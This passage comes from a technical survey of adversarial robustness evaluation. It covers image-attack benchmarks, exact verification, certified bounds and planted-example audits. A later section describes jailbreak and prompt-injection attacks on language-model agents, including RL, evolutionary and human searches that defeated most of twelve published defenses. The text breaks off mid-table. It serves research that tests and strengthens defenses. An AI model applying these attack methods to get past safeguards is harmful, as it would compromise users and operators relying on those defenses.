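AttackBench is a benchmark for attacks. Cinà and colleagues used it to compare 102 of them on nine networks, with the same limit on forward and backward passes for each. They measured robust accuracy at every ε, not just one, which gives a curve that falls from clean accuracy to zero. The lowest result from any attack on each image defines a best-known curve. An attack's optimality score is

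$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-S_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-S_*}$$

where ρ(0) is clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero, and $S_a$ and $S_*$ are the areas under the attack's curve and the best-known one. The numerator is the area that the attack removes, and the denominator is the area that all the attacks together remove. A score of 1 therefore means that the attack matched the pool, which is not the same as finding every adversarial example.

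APGD was among the four attacks that consistently did best. The large difference between libraries' versions of APGD, described earlier, was often due to details such as the number of restarts or the loss. Cinà and colleagues also found attacks that crashed or mixed up the class labels. A report that says only "APGD" omits the implementation, which can matter more than the choice of attack.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used the same score to build new ensembles. They point out that AutoAttack provides no way to check how close its result is to the best known one or to trade computation for accuracy. Their program starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the score most per query. They used 17 models to learn the allocation and tested it on 13 others.

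With 12,000 queries per image, the new ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 10 of the 13 models under the usual limit on the largest pixel change, on 12 under a limit on straight-line distance, and on all 13 under a limit on the sum of the changes. At its standard ε, AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries.

The differences are small under the usual limit. AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on the 13 models, and the largest new ensemble between 99.1% and 99.9%. Under the straight-line limit, AutoAttack scored as low as 93.7% on one ImageNet model. The comparison probably favours the new ensembles a little, because the best-known curve comes from the same pool of attacks as they do. Scionis and colleagues also estimated AutoAttack's curve by joining ten points with straight lines, which tends to make the estimate too high where the true curve bends inward.

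### PGD evaluations in 2026

Many researchers still evaluate models with a simple PGD attack, and old mistakes recur. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) studies classifiers that detect network intrusions. Earlier work by the same researchers had found PGD weaker than a one-step attack, a result reviewers rightly questioned. The 2026 paper tried five step sizes with ten steps and found that the conventional one, the largest ε divided by the number of steps, gave the weakest attack. It recommends recalculating the step size as ε divided by the number of steps for each ε. This is still a poor choice, because ten steps of ε/10 also weakened the original tests of the ensemble-diversity defense.

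*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compares ten-step PGD with a 200-step reference. The ten-step attack ranked 20 models almost identically with one restart and with five (rank correlation above 0.97). But robust accuracy after ten steps was almost uncorrelated with how much further it fell by 200 steps (0.03 with one restart, −0.01 with five, over 42 cases). Repeating a short attack can therefore give very stable results without showing which models would lose the most accuracy under a longer one. A score based on how far the attack lowers the model's margin predicted this further drop much better, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.81.

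Watching the attack's progress doesn't solve the problem either. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded 20-step PGD runs on small networks trained to recognize clothing. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and similar stability of the gradient direction. The number of steps before the label changed did distinguish them, but counting those steps is close to measuring robust accuracy itself.

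### A minimum test or a sufficient one

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the ultimate attack. The evidence supports this well, since the ensemble would have corrected nearly every published figure in their test and takes little effort to run. If a designer reports a higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack gives, the AutoAttack figure is the tighter upper bound.

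Treating AutoAttack as sufficient also assumes that the new model resembles those on which it has been reliable. This is fairly safe for a plain adversarially trained network, since better attacks have lowered the result by only a fraction of a point. It is much less safe for a network with an unusual component. AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense, and it fails outright against certain randomized ensembles. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) relies on RobustBench and AutoAttack for networks trained by a new method, oscillatory predictive learning. The results may be accurate, but the benchmark's record comes almost entirely from other kinds of network.

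Some researchers also run a weaker version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts APGD from 100 steps to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. It argues that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early and that FAB was ineffective against its models. The reduced version is reasonable for ranking models under one protocol, but it gives a looser bound on robust accuracy than standard AutoAttack, and its results aren't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

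Even honest designers can also end up tuning their defenses to a known, fixed test. Suppose a designer trains ten variants of a defense, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%, and AutoAttack gives figures between 50% and 54% because some variants happen to mask gradients more than others. The designer publishes the variant with 54%, which has the largest attack gap. The more variants people try, the more the leaderboard selects for whatever AutoAttack misses. Croce and colleagues foresaw this, and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks against any entry. Those submissions corrected the MeanSparse and neural ODE figures, but the protection covers only models that someone has attacked.

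## Tests on models where the right answer is known

Comparing two attacks gives only a lower bound on the weaker attack's gap. To measure the whole gap, a tester has to know which images are truly robust. A computer can work this out exactly for some small networks. For some larger ones, it can prove that part of the test set is robust, which gives an upper bound on the gap. A tester can also plant an adversarial example in a model and check whether the attack finds it.

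### Exact verification

An exact verifier represents the network as a set of equations and checks whether they give any image in the ball a wrong label. Many image classifiers consist mostly of weighted sums, which are linear, and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Without the ReLUs' bend at zero, the problem would be a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

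Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, handle the bend with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. Let $z$ be the input of a ReLU and $h$ its output, and suppose that $z$ stays between $l$ and $u$ for every image in the ball. If $l\ge0$, the output always equals the input, and if $u\le0$, it is always zero. Such a ReLU is stable and needs no extra variable. For an unstable one, they write

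$$h\ge z,\qquad h\ge0,\qquad h\le z-l(1-a),\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

With $a=1$, the first and third conditions force $h=z$. With $a=0$, the second and fourth force $h=0$. For example, if $l=-2$, $u=3$ and $z=1$, then $a=0$ would require $h$ to be at least 1 and at most 0, which is impossible. The only solution is $a=1$ and $h=1$, and 1 is the ReLU's output for $z=1$.

The full program also contains the limit ε on each pixel value and the condition that some wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one. For each image, a solver then returns one of these results:

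- pixel values that satisfy every condition, which are an adversarial example;
- a proof that no such values exist, so the image is robust;
- no answer within the time limit, which was 20 minutes per image.

To find a proof, the solver first lets each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program with looser conditions. If this program has no solution, the image is robust. Otherwise the solver sets one $a$ to 0 and then to 1, and treats each case as a new problem. With $k$ unstable ReLUs there may be $2^k$ cases, and the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), an early verifier could take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons.

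In practice, the time depends much more on the number of unstable ReLUs and on the training method than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues measured these averages per image:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable | Time | Images unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, trained for provable bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 0% |
| MNIST, same architecture, adversarially trained | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3.0% |
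| MNIST, one hidden layer, trained for a different provable bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10, residual network, trained for provable bounds | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 0.3% |

The MNIST rows are for ε = 0.1 and the CIFAR-10 row is for ε = 8/255. Training for provable bounds minimizes an upper limit on the worst loss in the ball, which tends to leave most ReLUs stable. In the first row, over 95% of the images needed no splitting into cases. The largest network in the table was quick to verify but had only 27% clean accuracy. Exact results therefore come mainly from small networks and networks trained to make proofs easy, and attacks may fail more or less often on other networks.

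### Adversarial examples that PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues settled every MNIST test image for five combinations of network and ε, so the attack gap of PGD on them is known exactly. Dividing the gap by the share of images that are not robust gives the miss rate,

$$m=\frac{R_A-R}{1-R}$$

which is the share of breakable images that the attack leaves standing.

| Network | ε | Clean | PGD | True | Attack gap | Miss rate |
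|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, provable bounds | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 | 6% |
| Two hidden layers, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.71 | 7% |
| Convolutional, provable bounds | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 | 11% |
| Convolutional, provable bounds | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 | 12% |
| Convolutional, provable bounds | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 | 20% |

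None of these networks has a component designed to hide gradients, yet PGD overstated robust accuracy on all five, by almost ten points on the last. The miss rate counts images that the network mislabels without any attack as found by PGD, which makes PGD look more effective than it is. In the last row, the network mislabels 26.13% of the images without any attack, and PGD missed 43% of the remaining breakable images.

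The solver also finds the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image, so Tjeng and colleagues could check which images PGD missed. PGD nearly always succeeded when a small change was enough, but its success rate fell sharply as the smallest change needed approached ε. They suggest that when an image's nearest adversarial example is close to the edge of the ε-ball, PGD usually reaches one from only a few starting points. In principle, somebody could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples just inside that edge, so that it looks robust under PGD when it isn't.

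That analysis used PGD from one random starting point per image and predates AutoAttack, so its miss rates come from a fairly basic evaluation. A stronger attack would probably have found some of the adversarial examples that PGD missed.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured attack error as the distance between the change an attack found and the smallest change that would work. They used an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden neurons and 97% clean accuracy, and a second version trained with Mądry's method. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network give that label. They then used an exact verifier, Reluplex, to check whether a smaller change would work, and repeated the check at different distances until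 they knew the true minimum to within 0.001.

The verifier finished 81 of the 90 searches on the adversarially trained network. The attack's changes had an average size of 0.211, and the true minimum averaged 0.193. On the ordinary network, the verifier finished only 38 searches, and the averages were 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the true minimum. On both networks, the true minimum was on average about 12% smaller than the attack's change, and in many searches it was 30% or 40% smaller.

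The large errors occurred because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the known closest adversarial example, the attack found it, but random moves did not help much. If the attack did badly on an image for one wrong label, it often did badly for the others, so trying all nine labels doesn't give nine independent chances of success.

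They conclude that iterative attacks are close to optimal. That is fair for the average distance, but measured robust accuracy depends on how many images have an adversarial example within ε that the attack misses. If an image had the average distances above, an evaluation at ε = 0.2 would count it as robust although an adversarial example exists at 0.193. The results of Tjeng and colleagues show that such images can make up a fifth of those with an adversarial example within ε.

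The same proofs also provide evidence, independent of any attack, that adversarial training works. On the 35 searches that the verifier finished for both networks, Mądry's method raised the average minimum change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. The minimum fell in 7 of the 35, so the method made the network less robust on some inputs.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Many newer verifiers still split unstable ReLUs into cases, but they replace most of the linear programs with bound propagation, which passes lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer and runs efficiently on graphics processors. In the July 2026 round of an annual competition between verifiers, α,β-CROWN placed first of 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

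Its image benchmarks include residual networks for CIFAR-100 with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and a time limit of 100 seconds per image. The benchmark for VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, contains only 18 problems, and in some of them the attacker may change only one pixel. Two small vision transformers, with about 70,000 parameters each and 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, are tested at ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual perturbation limit. Verifiers can now handle networks much larger than 300 neurons, but how large depends heavily on the architecture and on ε.

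The share of these problems that a tool solves isn't a certified accuracy, because each benchmark's organizers choose the images. For the vision transformers, they removed images that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and images that a simple verifier could prove robust, which left only the hard cases.

Proofs can be wrong too, because verifiers are complicated programs. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore usually goes undetected unless some tool finds the adversarial example, which is the same limitation that attacks have.

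Rounding can also cause a verifier and the network to give different results for an image very close to a decision boundary, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. The 2026 rules therefore fix one software version for checking counterexamples. They also no longer allow inputs slightly outside the permitted region, since these could make a true property look false. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle every borderline case independently of the software.

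### Certified accuracy and the bracket

An evaluation can still use proofs when a verifier can't settle every image. The share of images it proves robust is the certified accuracy, $C$. Since attacks bound robust accuracy from above,

$$C\;\le\;R\;\le\;R_A$$

and the attack gap is at most $R_A-C$. (These are limits for the test images, and a claim about new images also needs confidence limits.)

Certified accuracy can be far below true robust accuracy, because fast verifiers use approximate bounds. Suppose a network has two classes, and for every image in the ball around a test image, the correct logit is $t+0.5$ and the other is $t$, where $t$ varies between 0 and 1 across the ball. The correct class always wins by 0.5, so the test image is robust. But a verifier that bounds each logit separately computes only that the correct one is at least 0.5 and the other is at most 1. These bounds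 guarantee a margin of only −0.5, so the verifier can't certify the image.

Training a network so that the bounds work well on it can give tighter results. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which combines fast interval bounds like those in the example with a tighter linear bound during training. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues had trained with this method, at ε = 0.3. Its published robust accuracy was 96.38%. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, and there was already a proof that the true figure was at least 93.32%.

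True robust accuracy therefore lies within a 0.64-point range, and the published figure was between 2.42 and 3.06 points too high. Only 6% or 7% of the images are breakable, so the original attack had missed between 40% and 46% of the breakable images. AutoAttack missed at most about 10% of them, and possibly none.

The proof can also be used to grade AutoAttack's component attacks. Square Attack alone gave a robust accuracy of 93.97%, nearly the same as the full ensemble, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss gave 94.88% and FAB gave 96.84%. A tester using only targeted APGD would have found a gap of 1.56 points between the proven and measured accuracy. They might have attributed all of it to looseness in the proof, although at least 0.92 points came from the attack's failure to find adversarial examples.

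For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the proof and the attack are usually much further apart:

| Network | Clean | Proved robust | Robust under attack | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST at ε = 0.3, CROWN-IBP (Zhang and colleagues) | 98.38% | 93.32% | 93.96% | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, provable bounds (Tjeng and colleagues) | 27.07% | 22.40% | 22.71% | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP (Jung and Szyller) | 35.94% | 25.82% | 30.62% | 4.80 |
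| CIFAR-10, top of RobustBench in April 2026 | 93.68% | no proof | 73.71% | 73.71 |

The gap in the second row is narrow because Tjeng and colleagues used an exact verifier, which also found adversarial examples that PGD had missed. In the third row, Jung and Szyller report 25.82% as robust accuracy without further qualification. It appears to be the certified figure, because their PGD attack succeeded on 14.80% of the correctly classified images, which implies a robust accuracy of 30.62% under attack.

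The 4.80-point gap between the upper and lower figures could come from weak attacks, loose proofs, or both. Jung and Szyller used only 20 steps of PGD, so a better attack might lower the upper figure. They also computed bounds without splitting any ReLUs into cases, so a slower verifier that splits them might raise the lower figure. Nobody can tell how much each contributes until someone tries a better attack or a slower verifier.

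In the last row, no image has a proof of robustness, so the only lower bound is zero. The 25.82% in the row above cannot be used instead because it applies to a different network. Stronger attacks have lowered AutoAttack's results on ordinary adversarially trained networks by only fractions of a point. This suggests that most of the gap between the bounds comes from the missing proofs, although this evidence is again only a comparison between attacks.

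Tjeng and colleagues' verifier ran out of time on many images for an MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, so it could only place the network's robust accuracy between 69.19% and 85.64%. They then set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero and rescaled the rest. This raised the lower bound to 81.74% but only reduced the upper bound to 84.97%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The two networks differ, but most of the original gap probably came from robust images that the verifier could not prove robust in time.

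A better verifier doesn't always help this much. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bounds, *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reports a certified accuracy of 26.48% with those bounds and 27.09% with linear or mixed-integer programming. Training had already made the interval bounds fairly tight.

### The binarization test

Most published defenses are too large for exact verification and have no useful certificate. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) instead test the attack on a slightly modified model that is certain to have an adversarial example. Unlike indicators of attack failure, which detect known symptoms in an attack's behavior, this test checks whether the attack can find an adversarial example that exists.

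The test keeps everything except the model's last layer, so an attack faces nearly the same obstacles as in the original model. For one test image $x$, it works as follows.

1. Draw 999 random images from inside the ε-ball, keeping them slightly away from its edge, and add $x$ itself.
2. Draw one more image from a corner of the ball, where every pixel value differs from $x$ by ε.
3. Run all of these images through the model up to its last layer and record the resulting features.
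4. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that it puts $x$ and the inner images in class 0 and the corner image in class 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
5. Rescale the new layer's outputs to the range of the original logits, and shift its decision boundary close to the corner image, which makes the test harder.
6. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from $x$.

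The attack succeeds if it finds any image in the ball that the new model assigns to class 1. The corner image is one such image, so the new model's true robust accuracy is zero and a perfect attack would always succeed. The attack doesn't have to find the corner image itself, because the new layer also assigns nearby images to class 1.

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on 512 CIFAR-10 images for each of 13 published defenses, using the attack from that defense's original evaluation. An attack passed if it succeeded on at least 95% of the images. They also tried randomly chosen images from the ball. If random search succeeds often, the test is too easy to reveal much about the attack.

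Eleven of the 13 original evaluations failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11 defenses involved, so in those cases the test confirmed known errors. No one had independently broken the other two, and Zimmermann and colleagues took the failed tests as a reason to try.

The first was a defense by Sarkar and colleagues, with a published robust accuracy of 60.15%. The original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the modified models because of a mistake in the evaluation code. Layers that normalize the network's internal values kept updating their statistics, so the model changed during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze these layers and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The new attack found an adversarial example for 100% of the modified models and reduced the real defense's robust accuracy to at most 1%. The original attack gap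 was therefore at least 59 points.

The second was a detector by Yang and colleagues. For detectors, the planted example must both change the label and evade the detector. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass if the detector rarely flags examples in the modified problem, so there is also an inverted test, in which the attack must find an example that the detector flags. The original attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one, and the code showed that it had targeted only the classifier. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

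### Flawed evaluations that passed

Two evaluations passed the test although they were wrong. One was for EMPIR, the defense by Sen and colleagues that combines networks with low-precision arithmetic. The attack worked, but the evaluation used it to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label. If the model had already mislabelled an image, the attack could push the image back to the correct label, and the evaluation would count it as robust. The modified models in the test classify every starting image correctly, so the two labels are always the same and the mistake has no effect.

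The other was for a form of adversarial training by Zhang and Wang. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of the modified models, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder even with ten times as many inner images, so almost any attack would have passed. Croce and Hein had measured 36.64% robust accuracy for this defense, against a published 60.6%. The published figure was therefore at least 24 points too high, yet its evaluation passed the test.

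Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for trusting an attack. The test covers the attack and most of the model, but not the original last layer or the way the evaluation uses the attack's results. Some attacks also need changes to run on two classes, such as those that use the DLR loss, which requires at least three logits. The planted example may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the defense's training never shaped the new decision boundary that produces it.

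Adjusting the test's difficulty helps separate weak attacks from strong ones. On a defense by Mustafa and colleagues, PGD had reduced accuracy to 32.32%, APGD to 8.16% and FAB to 0.71%. When Zimmermann and colleagues moved the decision boundary closer to the planted image, PGD and APGD scored worse, but FAB still succeeded every time. They recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack scores almost perfectly, then checking that random search does much worse. If no setting meets both conditions, the attack has failed.

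Because of this adjustment, the score doesn't estimate the miss rate. An attack that finds 96% of the planted examples may not find 96% of the real ones, because the score depends on the setting. The test can still expose a large error, though it isn't precise enough to measure a small one.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the published robust accuracy is wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a failed evaluation to a mathematical proof with a mistake in it, which leaves the theorem without support although the theorem may still be true. Four of the stronger attacks that had broken defenses also failed the test, although they scored better than the original attacks. They were good enough to refute the published claims, but their scores suggest that a still better attack may exist.

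### Canaries in the training data

Jung and Szyller's 2026 audit plants something in the training data instead of in the finished model. They take about 1% of the training images and give each a wrong label, usually the one that a reference model ranks second. They choose images that look easy to push across a decision boundary, using the score

$$s(x)=m(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

where $m(x)$ is here the reference model's margin between the correct class and the runner-up. The score estimates the smallest margin an attacker could reach within ε, and the images with the lowest scores become the canaries.

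After ordinary robust training, the test keeps only the canaries whose wrong labels the model has learned. It then runs 20 steps of PGD to check whether a change of at most 8/255 restores the original label. A CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry's method learned 67.40% of the wrong labels, and PGD reversed 91.10% of those. A conventional attack succeeded on only 36.82% of correctly classified test images. For TRADES the figures were 64.29% and 38.65%.

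Jung and Szyller describe the difference as failures that standard evaluation largely misses. This is true only in that an average over the test set doesn't single out its weakest inputs. Jung and Szyller chose fragile training images as canaries and mislabelled them, so PGD should succeed on them more often. But selection isn't the only reason. PGD still reversed 53.91% of the learned labels on randomly chosen TRADES canaries, probably because the network has to make a small exception for a mislabelled image among similar images with the original label.

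The audit also doesn't guarantee that any input within ε of a canary gets the original label. If PGD fails to find one, the tester can't tell whether the attack was too weak or no such input exists, just as in an ordinary evaluation. In the binarization test, an adversarial example always exists, so every failure means the attack missed it.

The canary audit measures how weak a model is on chosen inputs, not how many adversarial examples an attack missed in the test set. A recovery rate of 91.10% is compatible with either no attack gap or a large one. Jung and Szyller say the audit isn't evidence about an average sample.

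Canaries provide a limited check on certificates, because a single counterexample inside a certified region would refute the certificate. Jung and Szyller tested CROWN-IBP and randomized smoothing, which certifies a model's majority answer under random noise. They tried to restore the canaries' original labels within the certified distances and found no violations. For CROWN-IBP, the average certified distance was 0.0459 for ordinary images but only 0.0090 for canaries, which is well below 8/255 (about 0.031).

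## Language models as targets of attacks and as builders of them

A language model is a neural network that generates text. Companies now connect these models to email, files and other tools so the models can carry out tasks as agents. Attacks on them take two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a message or document that the model reads while working for someone else. Tests of defenses usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack achieved its aim. This rate corresponds to error under attack, so a weak search for attacks makes it too low.

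### Twelve defenses tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The designers had typically tested with either a fixed list of known attack texts or a generic search program given little computation, and had not adapted either one to the defense.

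Three of the defenses add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate detector, and two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Nasr and colleagues had four kinds of search available:

- gradient methods, which carry image attacks over to text;
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on the defended system's responses;
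- evolutionary search, in which a language model revises the most promising earlier attempts;
- people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

They attacked each defense with the methods they expected to work best, and used gradients against only one defense. They followed the test procedure from each defense's original paper and added some benchmarks, so the success rates aren't always comparable between defenses. They checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't just exploited a weakness in the scoring.

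Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two of the three defenses that train a model on attacks. Against the third, MetaSecAlign, a fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time and evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. The table gives results for seven other defenses on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office work, books travel and handles messages. Each defense protects either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 Mini.

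| Defense | Gemini, fixed attack | Gemini, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

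The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. Testing a new defense on that model with that attack would therefore have shown perfect robustness, whatever the defense did. In the search column, Spotlighting seems to lower the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, but both figures are lower bounds from a single search per case, and Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would raise them.

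PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Robust accuracy for images counts errors on clean inputs as failures, but an attack success rate does not count failures on ordinary tasks, so a system that refuses every request gets a perfect score.

On a third model, Llama 3.3, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without any information about how MELON works, and in 95% with it. Against another defense, Data Sentinel, the trained attacker's scores were uniformly low at first, then rose steeply once it had found a few partial successes, so stopping early could have made the defense look more robust than it was.

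### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues could compare the competition with evolutionary search for 29 combinations of defense and model. For each one, at least one human participant succeeded, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. The search's attack gap was therefore at least 31 percentage points on these cases.

The comparison somewhat favors the human participants, because they had many independent tries at each case and the search had one run. Among the three participants who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage probably comes from pooling attempts, which also makes an ensemble of image attacks stronger than its members.

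An average over submissions can hide a defended system's failure. Against MELON on one version of Gemini, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without a defense. These rates help show how much effort an attack takes, but a single success is enough to show that the defended system can fail in that case.

### A larger space and a weaker search

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares language-model tests with the older image tests. Several of the differences it describes make an attack more likely to miss an adversarial input that exists.

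Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can only swap one token for another. The main obstacle is that gradients guide this search poorly, although they guide PGD well when it searches images. The number of candidates matters less, since twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form $10^{100}$ strings, far fewer than the $10^{3780}$ images in the usual CIFAR-10 ball. One standard gradient method queries the target model 512 times at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times in all, to choose 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues still call current gradient attacks on text unreliable.

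Researchers almost always let attackers of language models use any input, without a limit such as 20 tokens, because any input could lead to a harmful response. Without an ε-ball to bound the inputs, the true robust accuracy $R$ is hard to define. For example, a model that repeats a harmful passage on request has produced harmful text, but few people would count the request as a meaningful attack. Until testers agree on a set of allowed inputs, $R$ has no definite value, and two testers can disagree about it without either making a mistake.

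Many papers on language models state a query budget instead of a perturbation bound ε. The budget limits the attacker's effort rather than which inputs count. If a threat model allows 200 queries, the true robust accuracy depends on the best possible strategy for using them, and a failed attack shows only that one strategy didn't work. The tester also can't check the attack by running it at a very large ε, where every image classifier has to fail.

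The lack of certificates leaves the attack gap without an upper bound, though it doesn't widen the gap. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled guarantees for language models, because the objective isn't formally defined and the attack space has no clear boundary.

Agents that fix their sequence of actions before reading any outside text are a partial exception, because a hidden instruction can't change which tools they use. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the selected cases, so the results for the 12 defenses don't extend to every known design. The guarantee is narrow, though, because many useful tasks require an agent to choose its next action based on what it has just read.

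Rando and colleagues also report a more optimistic view, that jailbreak resistance might be simpler than image robustness because the model only has to avoid certain behavior in every context, instead of choosing the right class in each. That may make a defense simpler to build, but it doesn't make a failed attack any more informative.

### Graders that make mistakes

A wrong image label is easy to check, but deciding whether a paragraph is harmful takes some judgment, and researchers usually use another language model to grade it. The grader can wrongly flag harmless text or miss harmful text, so measured robust accuracy can be too low as well as too high.

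Suppose an attack truly succeeds in a share $s$ of cases. The grader recognizes a share $u$ of the successes and wrongly counts a share $v$ of the failures as successes. The measured success rate is then

$$\hat s=us+v(1-s)$$

With $u=0.8$ and $v=0.05$, the grader overstates a weak attack's true success rate of 10% as 12.5% and understates a strong attack's true rate of 60% as 50%.

Repeated attempts increase the chance of a false alarm. If a grader wrongly marks 0.1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, an attacker who makes up to 200 attempts and stops at the first marked success will appear to succeed about 18% of the time against a system that never fails.

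Rando and colleagues describe real grading errors in both directions. Many graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack may also fool both the model and the grader, so that a real success goes unrecorded. In the extreme case, a defense uses the grader itself as an output filter, which blocks every output the grader would have counted as a success and guarantees the defense a perfect score.

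Optimized attacks also tend to exploit the grader's weaknesses. In the test of StruQ, the attacking model learned to score highly with outputs that were not meaningful evidence about the defense. The hand-checking by Nasr and colleagues is therefore important because it removes the false successes, the $v(1-s)$ term. Every remaining success is genuine, so the figure is again a lower bound on the true error. Hand-checking does not correct for missed successes, which add to the attack gap.

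*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran four families of automated jailbreak attack against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. It also put every apparent success through an independent second judgment. The attacks made hundreds of thousands of attempts, so a grader that wrongly marked only 0.1% of them as successes would have reported hundreds of false successes. Rechecking apparent successes can remove such errors, but it can't recover a real success that the first grader missed.

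Companies often silently update models that outsiders can reach only over the internet. If an attack works in March and fails in June, the June result may be correct for a patched model, but it is not evidence about whether the March result was right.

### Can a program build an adaptive attack?

All of this makes expert testing more valuable, and experts are scarce. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defense. Even Yao and colleagues, who introduced their search program in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), wrote that fully automated techniques could not discover truly new attacks.

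Language models that write and run code offer a more direct test of the claim. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked such models to break published image defenses. They filtered 612,495 papers automatically and then by hand, and found 211 distinct defenses with public code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of effort, often because it depended on outdated software. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers, and they added 24 from a teaching course whose code is deliberately easy to analyze.

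For each defense, the agent gets the source code, a working version of the model, 1,000 images and a limit on the changes, normally 8/255 for colour images. It may also get the defense's paper, which didn't help in early experiments. It has to return altered images within the limit, and it succeeds if the model's accuracy on them is below half its clean accuracy. This can be measured directly, so no grader is needed.

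Agents designed for other programming tasks broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues therefore built one that works in four steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got this far on the 51 research implementations:

| Step | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the model on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the computation differentiable | 22 |
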